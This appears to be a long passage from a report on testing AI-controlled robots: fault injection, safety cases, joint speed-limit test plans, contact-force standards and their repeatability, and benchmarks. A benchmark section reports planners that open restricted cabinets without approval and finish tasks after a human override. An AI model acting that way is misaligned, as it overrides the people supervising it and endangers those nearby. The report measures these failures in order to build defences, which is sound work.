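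Finding and fixing such faults does not quickly produce a very low failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extrapolated that trend to a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission and calculated that finding the last necessary bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and consider them too low to confirm by testing. The robot target is slightly above that rate. A fleet of 10,000 robots could collect 6.8 million hours in about four months, but most makers have far fewer robots and need the evidence before they sell them.

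### Combining calculation with deliberate faults

Engineers therefore calculate low failure rates from the parts of a system and test whether the assumptions behind the calculation hold. *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform* (2021) gives about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour as a realistic rate for aircraft hardware. If all those failures were dangerous, one such channel would be more than 20 times too unreliable for the 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ target. With two channels, the protection disappears only if one fails while the other is still broken:

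rate of losing both ≈ 2 × λ² × τ

λ is the failure rate of each channel and τ is the average time a failed channel stays broken. If the system finds and repairs a fault within an hour, it loses both channels about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If the fault goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours, the rate is a thousand times higher but still within the target.

The formula assumes that the channels fail independently. If 5% of failures disable both at once, those failures alone add 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which exceeds the target. Engineers have to check the architecture for causes that both channels share and get λ from component data. Neither step shows whether the finished drive detects a broken sensor.

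Fault injection tests whether a limit still holds when something fails. A tester disconnects the sensor, freezes its reading or cuts the power, and records the response. If the drive catches all of 300 injected sensor faults, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of such faults. For a sensor that fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, missed faults would then occur at most about 10⁻⁷ times per hour. At one minute each, the 300 tests take five hours. The injected faults have to resemble real ones, because a drive that catches every disconnected cable may still miss a sensor that drifts slowly.

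*Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes a simulator that covers both sudden and gradual faults in actuators, sensors and grippers. The simulator changes the motor's strength or the joint's freedom to move, which is closer to a real breakdown than adding noise to the commands. Laboratories can also repeat dangerous faults in simulation without wrecking a robot. But *EAST* (2026), which injects faults into digital copies of robots, treats tests on physical hardware as a separate step, because contact forces, sensing and controller timing can differ from the simulation.

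Joy's results show why the harness should measure the fault it delivers. Joy set delays of about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds in the arm's view of its surroundings, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history, so all three settings produced the same half-second delay. Anyone reading only the settings would have concluded that the arm coped with 1.5 seconds. Joy also ran a scripted planner through the same faults as the language model. Leaving aside corrupted plans, each succeeded in 55% of 60 runs, so the failures came from the physical faults, not the model. With corrupted plans, the model's success rate fell to zero because a format check acted as a safety function should, rejecting the damaged plans and ending the run before the arm could act on them.

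Joy ran only five trials for each fault at each strength. Even if all five succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%.

### What a safety case adds

Calculations and test results show that a robot is safe to use only when an argument connects them to that claim. A safety case makes this argument by breaking the claim into smaller ones and giving evidence for each. For a joint-speed limit, a contact calculation supports the claim that the limit is low enough for the people nearby. Measurements with an external encoder support the claim that the drive stops the joint in time, and failure data and fault-injection tests support the claim that the drive will rarely be out of action. The maker must also show that no command can reach the motor by another route, and that the robot in the factory has the same firmware and settings as the one tested in the laboratory.

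Setting the claims out this way makes the weakest one easier to see. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) separates proof that a system obeys its rules from evidence that obeying them keeps the world safe. *Safe-ROS* (2025) proves mathematically that a safety monitor's logic is correct, but still calls for a full safety argument because the proof leaves out perception errors, message delays and uncertainty in the actuators.

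A safety case can also create false confidence if its writers look only for evidence that supports it. For any claim, an outside assessor should be able to identify an observation that would disprove it and find a test in the evidence pack that could have produced that observation.

### A test plan for one joint

The following plan covers a speed limit that a safety-rated drive enforces on the base joint of a small arm. The joint turns about a vertical axis. The numbers are illustrative, and another arm would use its own declared values.

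The maker first declares the envelope. The joint never exceeds 2.0 rad/s with a load of up to 3 kilograms, at up to 1,000 commands a second and on a supply of 44 to 52 volts. The drive trips at 1.85 rad/s, which leaves 0.1 rad/s for the speed the joint gains in the 10 milliseconds before the drive reacts and 0.05 rad/s for measurement error. The joint then brakes at 10 rad/s² from a peak of 1.95 rad/s and stops about 205 milliseconds after the trip, so the maker declares a stopping time of 220 milliseconds. In the safe state, the joint is stopped with the motor torque off and the brake closed until a person resets the drive.

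The laboratory measures the joint's speed with an encoder of its own. The smallest speed an encoder can register is one step divided by the time between readings. An encoder with about a million steps per turn, read every millisecond, resolves 0.006 rad/s. One with 4,096 steps resolves 1.5 rad/s, which is too coarse to check this limit unless the laboratory averages the readings over a longer time.

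| Test | What the laboratory does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal commands | Runs 1,000 ordinary moves up to 1.8 rad/s, with no load and with 3 kg | No stops |
| Excessive commands | Requests 2.1, 3 and 10 rad/s in both directions, with the ordinary speed clamp off | Speed never above 2.0 rad/s; at rest within 220 ms of the trip |
| Malformed input | Sends a million damaged, incomplete, repeated or random messages | No hangs; no movement from an invalid message |
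| Load | Repeats the tests above at 10, 200 and 1,000 commands a second, with the robot's computer fully busy | Same limits on speed and stopping time |
| Other command paths | Sends excessive commands through the teaching pendant, the service port and the motor's data cable | Speed never above 2.0 rad/s |
| Sensor fault | Freezes, disconnects or offsets one joint sensor, 300 times each | Safe state every time, within 220 ms of a detectable fault |
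| Power loss | Cuts power to the controller, the drive and the whole robot in turn, 100 times each | Speed never above 2.0 rad/s; no movement when power returns |

The nominal test supplies the baseline requested in the forum reply. A thousand moves without a stop indicate a nuisance-stop rate below 0.3%, which could still mean one or two nuisance stops a day for a robot that makes 500 moves a day. In the second test, the ordinary clamp has to be off. Otherwise it would keep the joint below 1.85 rad/s, and a safety function that doesn't work would pass.

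Malformed input can get past a check, and testing with ordinary commands won't reveal this. For example, calculations such as zero divided by zero produce a special value called "not a number". Any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false. A program that blocks a command only if its speed is greater than 2.0 will therefore let "not a number" through to the motor.

A frozen position sensor is dangerous because the measured speed is zero even if the joint is moving. The drive can detect the fault by comparing two sensors. At 1.5 rad/s, their readings differ by 0.015 radians after 10 milliseconds, which is enough to trigger a stop if the drive tolerates a difference of 0.01 radians. When the joint is still, the readings agree and the drive can't detect the fault, so the laboratory has to freeze the sensor during a movement as well as at rest.

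Power loss is a harder test for a shoulder joint, because gravity speeds up a descending arm until the brake closes. Without friction, a uniform arm 0.8 metres long, extended horizontally, would accelerate at about 18 rad/s². If the brake took 50 milliseconds to close, the arm would speed up by 0.9 rad/s and could exceed the limit without any command. The maker would then need a faster brake or a lower limit for downward movement.

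For every run, the evidence pack should record:

- the versions of the model, firmware and configuration, the load and the operating mode;
- the requested speed, the speed passed to the motor, and the speeds from the robot's sensor and the external encoder, on one clock;
- the fault that the laboratory requested and the fault that the robot received;
- the reason for each intervention, the time it took and the final state;
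- any hang, restart or abandoned run.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) has a useful format for recording interventions, which includes the time, the action, the type of violation and an identifier for the broken condition. A shared clock matters because a joint accelerating at 10 rad/s² changes speed by 0.05 rad/s in five milliseconds, so a timing error that small could use up this plan's whole margin for measurement error.

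The laboratory fixes the pass criteria before it starts. One confirmed speed above 2.0 rad/s fails the robot, however many other runs went well.

### When a change requires a new test

A passed test applies to the robot as tested. Any change to the drive's firmware or safety settings requires repeating the whole test plan, because a small repair can alter timing or create a new way to bypass the check. Gariepy similarly requires SSC's tests for malformed input, enforcement and stopping to be rerun after changes to how the board enforces limits, reads messages or stops the robot. Schäbe and Braband reason the same way about accumulated hours and usually regard a component with a bug fix as a different component.

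If the drive works independently of the model, the laboratory need not repeat every test when the model changes. It should repeat the nominal test, because the new model may reach the limit more often. It should also repeat the load test if the model shares a computer or data cable with any part of the check. A robot like Figure's Helix 02 needs more testing because its neural network also controls the whole body, so an update could change how the robot reaches its safe state.

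Because of this independence, much of the evidence does not have to be collected again each time the AI models change. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) observes that a software update to an automated vehicle would restart a validation effort based on failure-free hours. If 10,000 robots each work 40 hours a week and receive a weekly update, each version collects at most 400,000 hours, which can only show that the failure rate is below 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A drive whose firmware stays the same for years can keep accumulating hours while the models that command it change.

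The drive's earlier operating hours still count as evidence only if the new model uses the drive in a similar way. The Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation hardware and software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket had a much greater horizontal acceleration, and on its first flight in 1996 a number grew too large for the software to convert. The main and backup computers both crashed, and the flight failed. A new learned controller that moves a joint faster or reverses it more often than the old one could expose an existing fault in the same way, so the maker should compare the new model's commands with the range that the drive has already handled.

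A heavier load or a new gripper can increase the joint's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in rotation). If it increases by a fifth, the same brake slows the joint at 8.3 rad/s² instead of 10. The stop then takes about 240 milliseconds and fails the 220-millisecond criterion, though no software has changed. After such a change, the laboratory needs to repeat the tests of excessive commands, sensor faults and power loss.

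Makers can ease these decisions by publishing what each update changes. *ECM Contracts* (2026), which proposes versioned descriptions of robot software components, found that checks on named changes predicted failures that checks on the interfaces alone had missed. A maker can also release a changed robot in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. Flight tests and earlier assurance give enough confidence to fly a small fleet for perhaps six months, and a clean record over that period then supports flying a larger fleet for the next six.

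## Which shared tests already exist, and do they give repeatable results?

Robot makers and test institutes already share tests of how hard a robot can push, how quickly it stops and how hard it hits. But a laboratory that wanted to run the test plan for one joint would have to build much of the equipment and write much of the procedure itself. Most of the shared tests use a working robot, so a pass doesn't show whether a limit would still hold if a sensor broke.

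### Pushing and stopping

According to ISO's listing, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 has two compulsory annexes on testing. Annex E covers the maximum force a robot can exert, and Annex H covers its stopping time and distance.

A maker runs the Annex E test to show that a robot is weak enough for Class I. Ferraro and colleagues explain that the tester measures the greatest clamping force with the arm pressing downwards and then sideways. Neither force may exceed 50 newtons. Software limits don't count, so the arm has to push as hard as its motors can. The force depends heavily on the arm's pose. A joint that produces 20 newton-metres pushes with 25 newtons at a point 80 centimetres away and with 100 newtons at 20 centimetres, so a tester who tried only the outstretched arm would pass a robot that should fail.

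The annex doesn't clearly define clamping force, and it gives two different contact areas, 0.5 cm² in its pressure calculation and 1 cm² in its table. The measured force should be about the same with either area, but the smaller area doubles the pressure. Ferraro and colleagues ask for clarification and consider the smaller area the more cautious choice.

The test result can change if the robot gets a stronger motor, but not if it gets a new learned controller. The standard requires the maker to tell the installer which tests to repeat after a parts change that could affect safety.

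Annex H takes up a single page, but makers' manuals show how they ran stopping tests under the 2011 edition. In Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, the tester moves one joint at a time at 33%, 66% and 100% of full speed, with four loads and three arm extensions, for up to 36 combinations per joint. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* describes stopping the shoulder and elbow while the arm is moving down, when gravity works against the brakes. Stopping time runs from the stop signal until the whole arm is still.

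The stopping test produces a table of times and distances rather than a pass or fail. The workplace designer uses it to decide how far from the robot to put a fence or sensor.

The manuals' tests move one joint at a time, but learned controllers usually move several at once. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping distances according to ISO 10218-1*, a page from an ABB manual, warns that the stopping time and distance can be longer when more than one joint is moving. Even if every joint stops as quickly as it did in the test, the movements add up. If an arm's hand is 0.8 metres from the shoulder and 0.4 metres from the elbow, and each joint turns another 0.1 radians in the same direction while stopping, the shoulder alone moves the hand 8 centimetres and the two joints together move it 12, so a designer who relied on the single-joint figure would put the fence too close.

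The figures also leave out the time before the stop signal. If a scanner takes 100 milliseconds to detect someone, a hand moving at one metre per second travels another 10 centimetres in that time.

### How hard a robot hits

Contact tests measure how hard a robot hits or squeezes and compare the result with the limits for each part of the body. The current method developed from *Technical Report* (2018) by RIA, the US robotics trade association. The report warned that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box" because it is only one component of the finished application. ISO based Annex N of ISO 10218-2 on that report. Denmark then proposed a more detailed specification, according to Vincent and Dossogne's *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications* (2021). This proposal led to ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and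 pressures* (2023), known as ISO/PAS 5672.

The instrument stands in for a part of the body. It has a force sensor behind a spring and a soft pad, with a pressure-sensitive film on top, and the tester chooses the spring and pad to match the body part. To test a pinch or crush, the tester fixes the instrument to a rigid support at a point where the robot could trap someone, runs the robot into it and records the highest force and pressure.

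A free impact is harder to reproduce, because a real arm or chest recoils. Under ISO/PAS 5672, the tester can either mount the instrument so that it moves when hit, or bolt it down and convert the reading. In the spring model, a robot with an effective mass of 20 kilograms that hits a chest at the highest permitted speed produces a peak force of 280 newtons. The same robot would produce about 343 newtons on a bolted-down instrument, which can't recoil. For a hand, which is much lighter, the bolted-down reading would be nearly six times too high. A small mistake in the conversion could therefore make a robot that exceeds the limit appear to pass, or one that meets it appear to fail.

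Robotiq's *Compliance of the Hand-E Gripper with ISO 10218-2:2025* describes how the company ran such a test on its own gripper. Its engineers fitted a calibrated force sensor with springs and pads that imitate fingers, hands and the lower arm. They closed the gripper on the sensor several times at maximum speed and force, and recorded the peak force. They tested the gripper on its own so that the result would not depend on any particular robot. Buyers who want an outside opinion can go to a test institute such as the Danish Technological Institute, whose *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* offers the same kind of measurement as impartial evidence for a machine's technical file.

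An ordinary robot repeats the same program, so the tester can put the instrument in its path and let it run. A learned controller has no fixed program, so the test may not capture its hardest impact. The tester would have to bypass the model and drive the arm into the instrument at the highest speed the robot's limits allow. A pass would then cover any motion the model might produce in that direction with that tool, as long as the limits hold.

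ISO restricts the specification to professional use, although it allows testers to use the methods for consumer or medical robots. The document leaves out friction, shearing and falls. It also gives no method for identifying dangerous contacts, so the tester has to decide where on the robot to measure and which body part to imitate.

ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the document. COVR, an EU-funded project to make robots in shared spaces safer, publishes its test protocols for free. Each protocol covers one ability of one kind of machine. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)* applies when a body part is trapped against something solid and contact will probably last longer than half a second. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object (peak pressure)* applies when the body part can move away. *Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021)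 applies when an operator reaches into a closing gripper to straighten an object and gets a hand caught against it.

COVR's toolkit also covers range of movement and stability. Range of movement should be the easiest of these to test consistently, because the tester only has to command the robot past its boundary and measure where it stops, without imitating a human body. All three contact protocols state that the risk assessment must come first. A pass means that one protective measure worked in one situation already identified as dangerous.

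### Do two laboratories get the same answer?

A shared test is of little use if the same robot passes in one laboratory and fails in another. In *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests*, Scibilia, Valori and colleagues (2021) compared contact measurements from several laboratories to see how much results vary when people run the same test under slightly different conditions. They said the precise procedure was still unclear to the companies that needed it. The abstract does not give the size of the differences, so the clearest available figure is for the instruments alone.

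That figure comes from DGUV, whose research institute put instruments from different manufacturers under the same load. Their readings typically differed by 5% to 10% of the maximum force. The institute also found that changing the stiffness of the springs and the weight of the moving parts affected how an instrument damped the blow and whether it vibrated. DGUV describes the institute's own device as highly reproducible, but an instrument can give consistent readings that still differ from those of another manufacturer's instrument.

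A 10% difference between instruments can change whether a robot passes. The limit for a trapped hand is 140 newtons, so a robot that passes with a reading of 133 newtons on one instrument would fail on another that reads 10% higher, at 146 newtons. To pass on both, its maker would have to aim for about 127 newtons on the first. In the spring model, force is proportional to speed, so the robot would have to move about 9% more slowly than if it only had to meet the limit on the first instrument. That reduction is small compared with the sixfold difference between the two formulas for a trapped hand.

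Pressure is harder to measure consistently than force. *Gestaltungshilfe fuer MRK Anwendungen*, a German-language guide to designing shared workplaces, lists poor repeatability among the problems with pressure measurements. It also notes that the pressure-measuring film cannot stretch and does not record how pressure changes during contact. Without that record, a tester cannot tell a brief spike at first touch from a squeeze that lasted half a second. An unreliable pressure reading can therefore determine the test result even when the force reading is sound.

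Laboratories can also disagree about which contacts to test. Hofbaur and Rathmair, in *Vergleichsmessungen für die Mensch-Roboter Kollaboration*, call safety assessment by risk analysis and measurement extremely complex and subjective. One engineer may test contact between the gripper and a hand, while another considers contact between the robot's elbow and a worker's head more dangerous. Their measurements could both be accurate and still lead to different speed limits. Joanneum Research's *CoHoMe*, a project within COVR, therefore compared the competence of safety engineers as well as the measurements of European test centres, and worked on a structured way to choose the contacts.

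In *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems*, Rathmair, Haspl and Hofbaur proposed three rounds of comparison between laboratories to harmonise the tests, because ISO/TS 15066 set limits without a uniform way to measure against them. ISO/PAS 5672 has since provided one. The comparisons by Scibilia and colleagues and by DGUV's institute predate ISO/PAS 5672, so they cannot show whether the new method made laboratories' results more consistent. To find out, several laboratories would have to test the same robot again using that method. Testing once with contact points fixed in advance and once with each laboratory choosing its own would separate measurement errors from differences in judgement.

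Comparing the forces that different robots apply requires an instrument outside the robot. NIST, the US national measurement institute, argued in 2015 that force readings from a robot's own controller depend on the abilities of the robot being tested. A robot with a poor force sensor might therefore record a hard push as a gentle one. ASTM, a standards organisation, applied the same reasoning to grippers in its 2026 practice F3756, in which a robotic hand squeezes a split object with force sensors between its parts. This lets anyone compare grip force across hands, but the practice sets no limit on that force.

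### Balance

A contact instrument cannot establish whether a humanoid will stay upright, and ISO 10218-1 offers little help because it excludes the hazards that arise when a robot arm moves about on a mobile platform. For personal care robots, which ISO 13482 covers, ISO has a collection of test methods that includes stability on slopes, steps and gaps, and during braking and acceleration. Each method specifies the apparatus, procedure and pass criteria. ASTM also has methods for driverless industrial vehicles, such as F3244, which tests whether a vehicle can get through a defined area with little clearance.

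Unlike a wheeled robot, which mostly has to avoid tipping when it stops on a slope, a walking robot has to keep correcting its balance. *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather, 2025), a set of slides by a director at ASTM, ranks stability as the leading safety concern for humanoids. No standard at the time fully addressed the risks of active balancing. Prather proposes that ASTM, NIST and the engineering association IEEE define how to measure stability, while ISO and its American counterpart ANSI define how a humanoid should behave when it starts to lose its balance.

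Even a simple push test would require choosing between the same push for every robot and a push scaled to each robot's weight. A push of 25 newton-seconds sets a 50-kilogram robot moving at half a metre per second, and by the capture-point formula it needs to put a foot about 14 centimetres ahead to recover. The same push sets a 25-kilogram robot of the same height moving twice as fast, so it has to step twice as far. Scaling the push to weight would make the test equally hard for both. But a person who stumbles into a light robot doesn't push it any more gently, so a test meant to represent accidents should use the same push for both.

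### The link that carries the stop command

The most thorough shared tests of behaviour under fault apply to communication over data cables. In many machines, a safety controller stops the drives by sending a message over the same network that carries ordinary commands. Safety over EtherCAT and PROFIsafe, both part of the IEC 61784-3 family of standards, set rules for such messages. Both assume the network is unreliable, so the sender gives each message an identity, a place in the sequence and a checksum, which is a short code computed from the contents. The receiver checks all three. If a message is damaged, out of order or from the wrong sender, or if none arrives before a timer runs out, the receiver goes to its safe state without waiting for a command.

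The timer limits how long a broken cable can go unnoticed. With a setting of 20 milliseconds, a hand moving at one metre per second travels 2 centimetres before the drive reacts, and then further while braking. A 16-bit checksum misses about one random corruption in 65,536, so the rules don't rely on it alone.

In a conformance test, the test equipment takes the place of the device at the other end of the cable. It sends correct messages first, then damaged, delayed, repeated and wrongly addressed ones, and checks how the product responds to each. The trade bodies behind the two systems, the EtherCAT Technology Group and PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, arrange this testing through recognised laboratories. Products from competing makers go through the same tests, and Gariepy's draft harness is meant to make this possible for speed and acceleration caps.

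A pass means that the device follows the communication rules and reacts correctly when the link fails. A device can still pass with a wrong speed limit or a worn-out brake. One test fits every device on the network because they all have to exchange messages in exactly the same format. Robot motion is less uniform, since a tabletop arm and a humanoid have different envelopes and safe states. A motion test could copy the method by having each maker declare its robot's limits and safe state in a common format, which the test equipment would read before sending bad commands.

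### Benchmarks for robots in simulation

Software benchmarks are much easier to rerun than physical tests because anyone can start from the same scene. One such benchmark, *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), measures whether a robot's software stays within its permissions and under human control. It runs entirely in simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms.

In one example, a robot has to fetch a mug but doesn't see it on the counter. The robot could look in a cabinet, but the cabinet holds fragile things and opening it requires a supervisor's approval. A planner that opens the cabinet without approval would still get full marks on an ordinary benchmark, because it completes the task.

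Qin and colleagues ran 125 scenarios, 25 for each of five kinds of problem: restricted actions, worsening sensors or delays, failures during the task, software upgrades, and human overrides. About a fifth of the scenarios had no fully correct answer, for instance because two policies contradicted each other. The table gives their main results for four planners. The first considers only the task. The second is modelled on SayCan, which also weighs whether an action is feasible. The third writes its own code, and the fourth has permission checks and a log.

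| Result | Task only | SayCan style | Code-writing | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (out of 1) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Restricted actions, as a share of actions | 34% | 5% | 34% | 0% |
| Upgrades detected | 40% | 68% | 40% | 100% |
| Human overrides detected | 0% | 0% | 56% | 100% |
| Tasks completed | 90% | 90% | 88% | 70% |

In the override scenarios, the first two planners detected none of the human interventions and completed every task. The planner with checks detected and obeyed all the interventions and completed 52% of the tasks. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would rank the first two planners higher, even though finishing a task after a person has told the robot to stop is a failure.

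These scores are better evidence about the benchmark than about real robots. The SayCan-style and code-writing planners are simplified imitations, and no VLA was tested. The SayCan-style planner seldom took restricted actions, largely because Qin and colleagues set it to rate unfamiliar actions as barely feasible, and those often happened to be restricted. All four planners scored at least 0.997 on recovery from failures, including the one that simply retried, so that test did not distinguish between them. Qin and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in use.

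Qin and colleagues published the code, scenarios and random seed, so others can repeat the experiment, which takes about six hours on one graphics processor. An exact repeat also needs the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the planner uses, which is outside the researchers' control. A rerun would be useful because the paper gives two figures for how often the code-writing planner detected worsening conditions, 40% in its description of the planner and 88% in its results.

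EmbodiedGovBench does not score speed, force or acceleration, so it cannot replace a test of motion limits. It does cover some hazards that those limits miss. For example, one of its rules forbids picking up a knife when nobody is supervising, and a check at the actuator boundary cannot enforce that rule.

Other benchmarks come closer to counting broken limits. Qin and colleagues point to Safety-Gymnasium and Safe-Control-Gym, which score how well a learning algorithm keeps to its constraints while it learns. SafeLIBERO, the simulated obstacle course from the experiments with safety filters, counts collisions by trained VLAs. Two studies of the same filter give limited evidence of how repeatable its results are. Hu and colleagues measured a collision rate of 31%, and Wilkinson and colleagues measured 27% when they reran the filter. With 1,600 runs in each study, chance would seldom produce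 a gap that large, so differences in counting rules or set-ups probably explain most of it.

### The tests compared

The last column of the table shows whether each test checks a limit itself or checks that the limit is still enforced when a fault occurs. Among the hardware tests, only the fieldbus tests are designed to introduce faults deliberately, and they check the communication link rather than the robot's motion.

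| Test | What it measures | Who can run it | Needs hardware? | Limit, or enforcement under fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class I force test (Annex E) | Strongest push, down and sideways | Makers and laboratories with a force sensor | Yes | Limit built into the machine |
| Stopping test (Annex H) | Time and distance from stop signal to standstill | Makers and laboratories | Yes | Response to a stop, without a fault |
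| Contact test (ISO/PAS 5672) | Force and pressure on an imitation body part | Installers, users and institutes with the instrument | Yes | Limit |
| COVR protocols | Contact, range of movement and stability, one situation at a time | Anyone with the equipment; protocols are free | Yes | Limit, with the protective measure working |
| Personal care robot tests | Stability, collisions and protective sensors | Makers and laboratories | Yes | Mostly limits |
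| Grasp-force practice (ASTM F3756) | Force of a robotic hand's grip | Laboratories with the split sensor | Yes | Neither; it supplies a measurement |
| Safety fieldbus conformance | Response to damaged, late or misaddressed messages | Laboratories recognised by the trade bodies | Yes | Enforcement under fault, for the link only |
| EmbodiedGovBench | Permissions, upgrades, recovery and human override | Anyone with a graphics processor and the language model | No | Enforcement of rules under simulated faults; no motion limits |
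| SafeLIBERO | Collisions and completed tasks | Anyone with the simulator | No | Limit, without a fault |

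## How did machinery safety come to share limits and tests?

The most widely used robot tests, for pushing, stopping and contact, come from standards for industrial machinery. Most of these standards are formally voluntary, yet competing makers have followed them for decades. Many factories, however, have disabled the protection the standards specify.

### Three layers of standards

Complete, separate safety rules for presses, lathes, conveyors and robots would repeat much of the same material, so standards bodies divide the rules into three layers. A type-A standard sets out general principles for all machines. ISO 12100, for example, describes how designers should assess and reduce risks. A type-B standard covers a safety aspect or a safeguard found on many kinds of machine. Examples are ISO 13849-1, which defines performance levels, and ISO 14119, which covers the interlocks on doors and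 other guards. A type-C standard covers one kind of machine, as ISO 10218 does for industrial robots.

When the layers conflict, the type-C standard prevails for machines built to it, as ISO states in the introduction to ISO 10218-1. For example, ISO 13849-1 lets a designer determine the required performance level from how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way, so two designers might reach different answers for the same arm. ISO 10218-1 removes much of that freedom by fixing levels for robot safety functions.

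Shared rules for AI-driven robots could be divided in the same way. A common format for declaring limits and a test that sends malformed commands would suit a type-B standard, because both arms and humanoids could use them. The safe state would belong in type-C standards, because it differs between kinds of robots. Whoever wrote the standard for a new kind of robot could then refer to the common test instead of inventing another.

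### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The EU's Machinery Directive sets goals that machines must meet and lets makers choose how to meet them. For instance, it requires control systems to be safe and reliable but does not specify a failure rate. The European edition of ISO 10218-1, published by the standards body CEN, offers "one voluntary means of conforming" and includes a table that matches the directive's requirements to the standard's clauses.

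A standard becomes a harmonised standard once the EU's Official Journal lists it. A maker who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that the robot meets the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. A maker who doesn't follow it has to make its own case that the design is safe enough, and a customer or inspector may not accept that case. Following the standard is usually cheaper and less risky, so makers normally do so even though it is voluntary.

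The presumption covers only the requirements matched in the table. The table marks noise, radiation and the directive's whole chapter on hazards from machines that move around as not covered, so a humanoid's maker could follow every clause of the standard and gain no presumption that the robot walks safely. The presumption also ends if the standard is no longer listed in the Official Journal. The table refers to a directive that the EU Machinery Regulation is replacing.

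ISO and CEN prepared the new edition of ISO 10218 together, so the European and international requirements are the same. Standards bodies in 34 European countries have to adopt it unchanged and withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027. The United States and Canada adopted the previous edition as ANSI R15.06 and CSA Z434, and in February 2025 their standards bodies were working on adopting the new one. A maker who designs a robot arm to ISO 10218 can therefore sell it in many countries without redesigning its safety functions for each.

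### Fourteen years between editions

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set PL d with Category 3, or the equivalent safety integrity level, as the default reliability for a robot's safety functions. A risk assessment could justify a different requirement, but the default was the same for a light tabletop arm and a robot that lifts car bodies. The edition also had no table of how hard a robot could press on each part of a person's body.

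In 2016, ISO published those contact limits separately in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. A technical specification needs less agreement than a full standard, so ISO could issue common limits while the evidence behind them was still provisional. Makers and installers had figures to use nine years before the next edition of the standard.

That edition took nearly eight years to prepare, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It replaced the single default with levels for individual safety functions, introduced Class I for weak robots, and added a compulsory annex on safety functions. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) says the change makes requirements "explicit rather than implied". A laboratory can check a named function against a stated level more easily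 than it can check whether controls meet a general duty to be reliable.

Most of ISO/TS 15066 moved into Part 2, which covers complete installations. ISO reasons that working alongside people is a property of the application, not of the robot alone, and the new edition of Part 1 does not use the term "collaborative robot". The distinction makes sense, because an arm that is safe with an empty gripper can be dangerous when it holds a screwdriver. But it assumes an installer decides which tools the robot will use. A robot under a learned controller may pick up the screwdriver itself, changing the application without anyone reassessing it.

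Eight years is more than twice the average time for an international standard. Such delays strengthen the case for writing standards for a robot's motion instead of for particular AI models.

Early publication also had a drawback. The 2025 edition apparently kept the provisional contact limits, although Fraunhofer IFF had calculated new ones during the revision. Once makers have designed products around a limit, changing it is costly, even when better evidence exists. The first limits for AI-driven robots should therefore include a date by which the committee must review them against new data.

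### Who pushed for adoption

Accident insurers had a financial reason to support the standards because they pay for treatment and compensation when machines injure workers. In Germany they also inspect factories, and DGUV's research institute helped derive the contact limits. Robot makers had a reason to take part too, since makers who help write a standard can keep it practical. The convenor of the ISO working group behind the new edition, Roberta Nelson Shea, works for Universal Robots. Makers are more likely to follow a standard they helped write, but they also gain influence over how strict it is. ISO gave safety authorities, employers and trade unions a chance to help with the drafting.

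Test institutes and certifiers help by giving buyers an outside opinion, but a certificate describes a machine only as it was on the day of the test. In its chapter of a 2006 report on German factories, the safety-equipment maker SICK wrote that 48% of its periodic inspections led to corrective action. SICK sells both safety devices and inspections, so it has an interest in finding faults, but its figure still suggests that equipment that passed when new may not pass later.

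Buyers had less influence. Two makers of safety switches, Elan and Schmersal, complained in the same report that customers hardly ever asked for the switches hardest to tamper with, even though many cost no more. By the early 2020s buyers were somewhat more attentive. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a German survey of 839 people, in which 56% said their companies considered tampering when they bought a machine and 23% said theirs did not.

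### How often people defeat safeguards

Defeating a protective device on a machine means disabling or bypassing it, for example by taping down a door switch so that the machine keeps running with the door open. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied the practice for Germany's accident insurers in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. They collected 940 general questionnaires from people connected with metalworking companies, and inspectors documented 202 cases in factories.

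The best-known result is that about 37% were defeated, which a press release on DGUV's website describes as a share of stationary industrial machines, but the report describes as a share of protective devices. The report's questionnaire asked what percentage of the protective devices on machines were permanently defeated, and what percentage temporarily. The average answers in the full report were 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to 36.8%.

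The share of machines with a defeated protective device can be much larger than the share of devices defeated. For example, if every machine had three devices and people defeated 37% of devices at random, 75% of machines would have at least one defeated device.

The 37% is also an average of people's estimates, not a count of devices in factories. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, mention more than 1,000 safety experts, but that total covers both parts of the study. Of the 940 general questionnaires, about 65% came from inspectors and safety specialists, and the rest from managers and others attending training courses. Company safety specialists put the figure at 32%, and inspectors at 38%. Individual answers varied widely, so the 37% is better evidence that defeating protective devices was common than of exactly how common it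 was.

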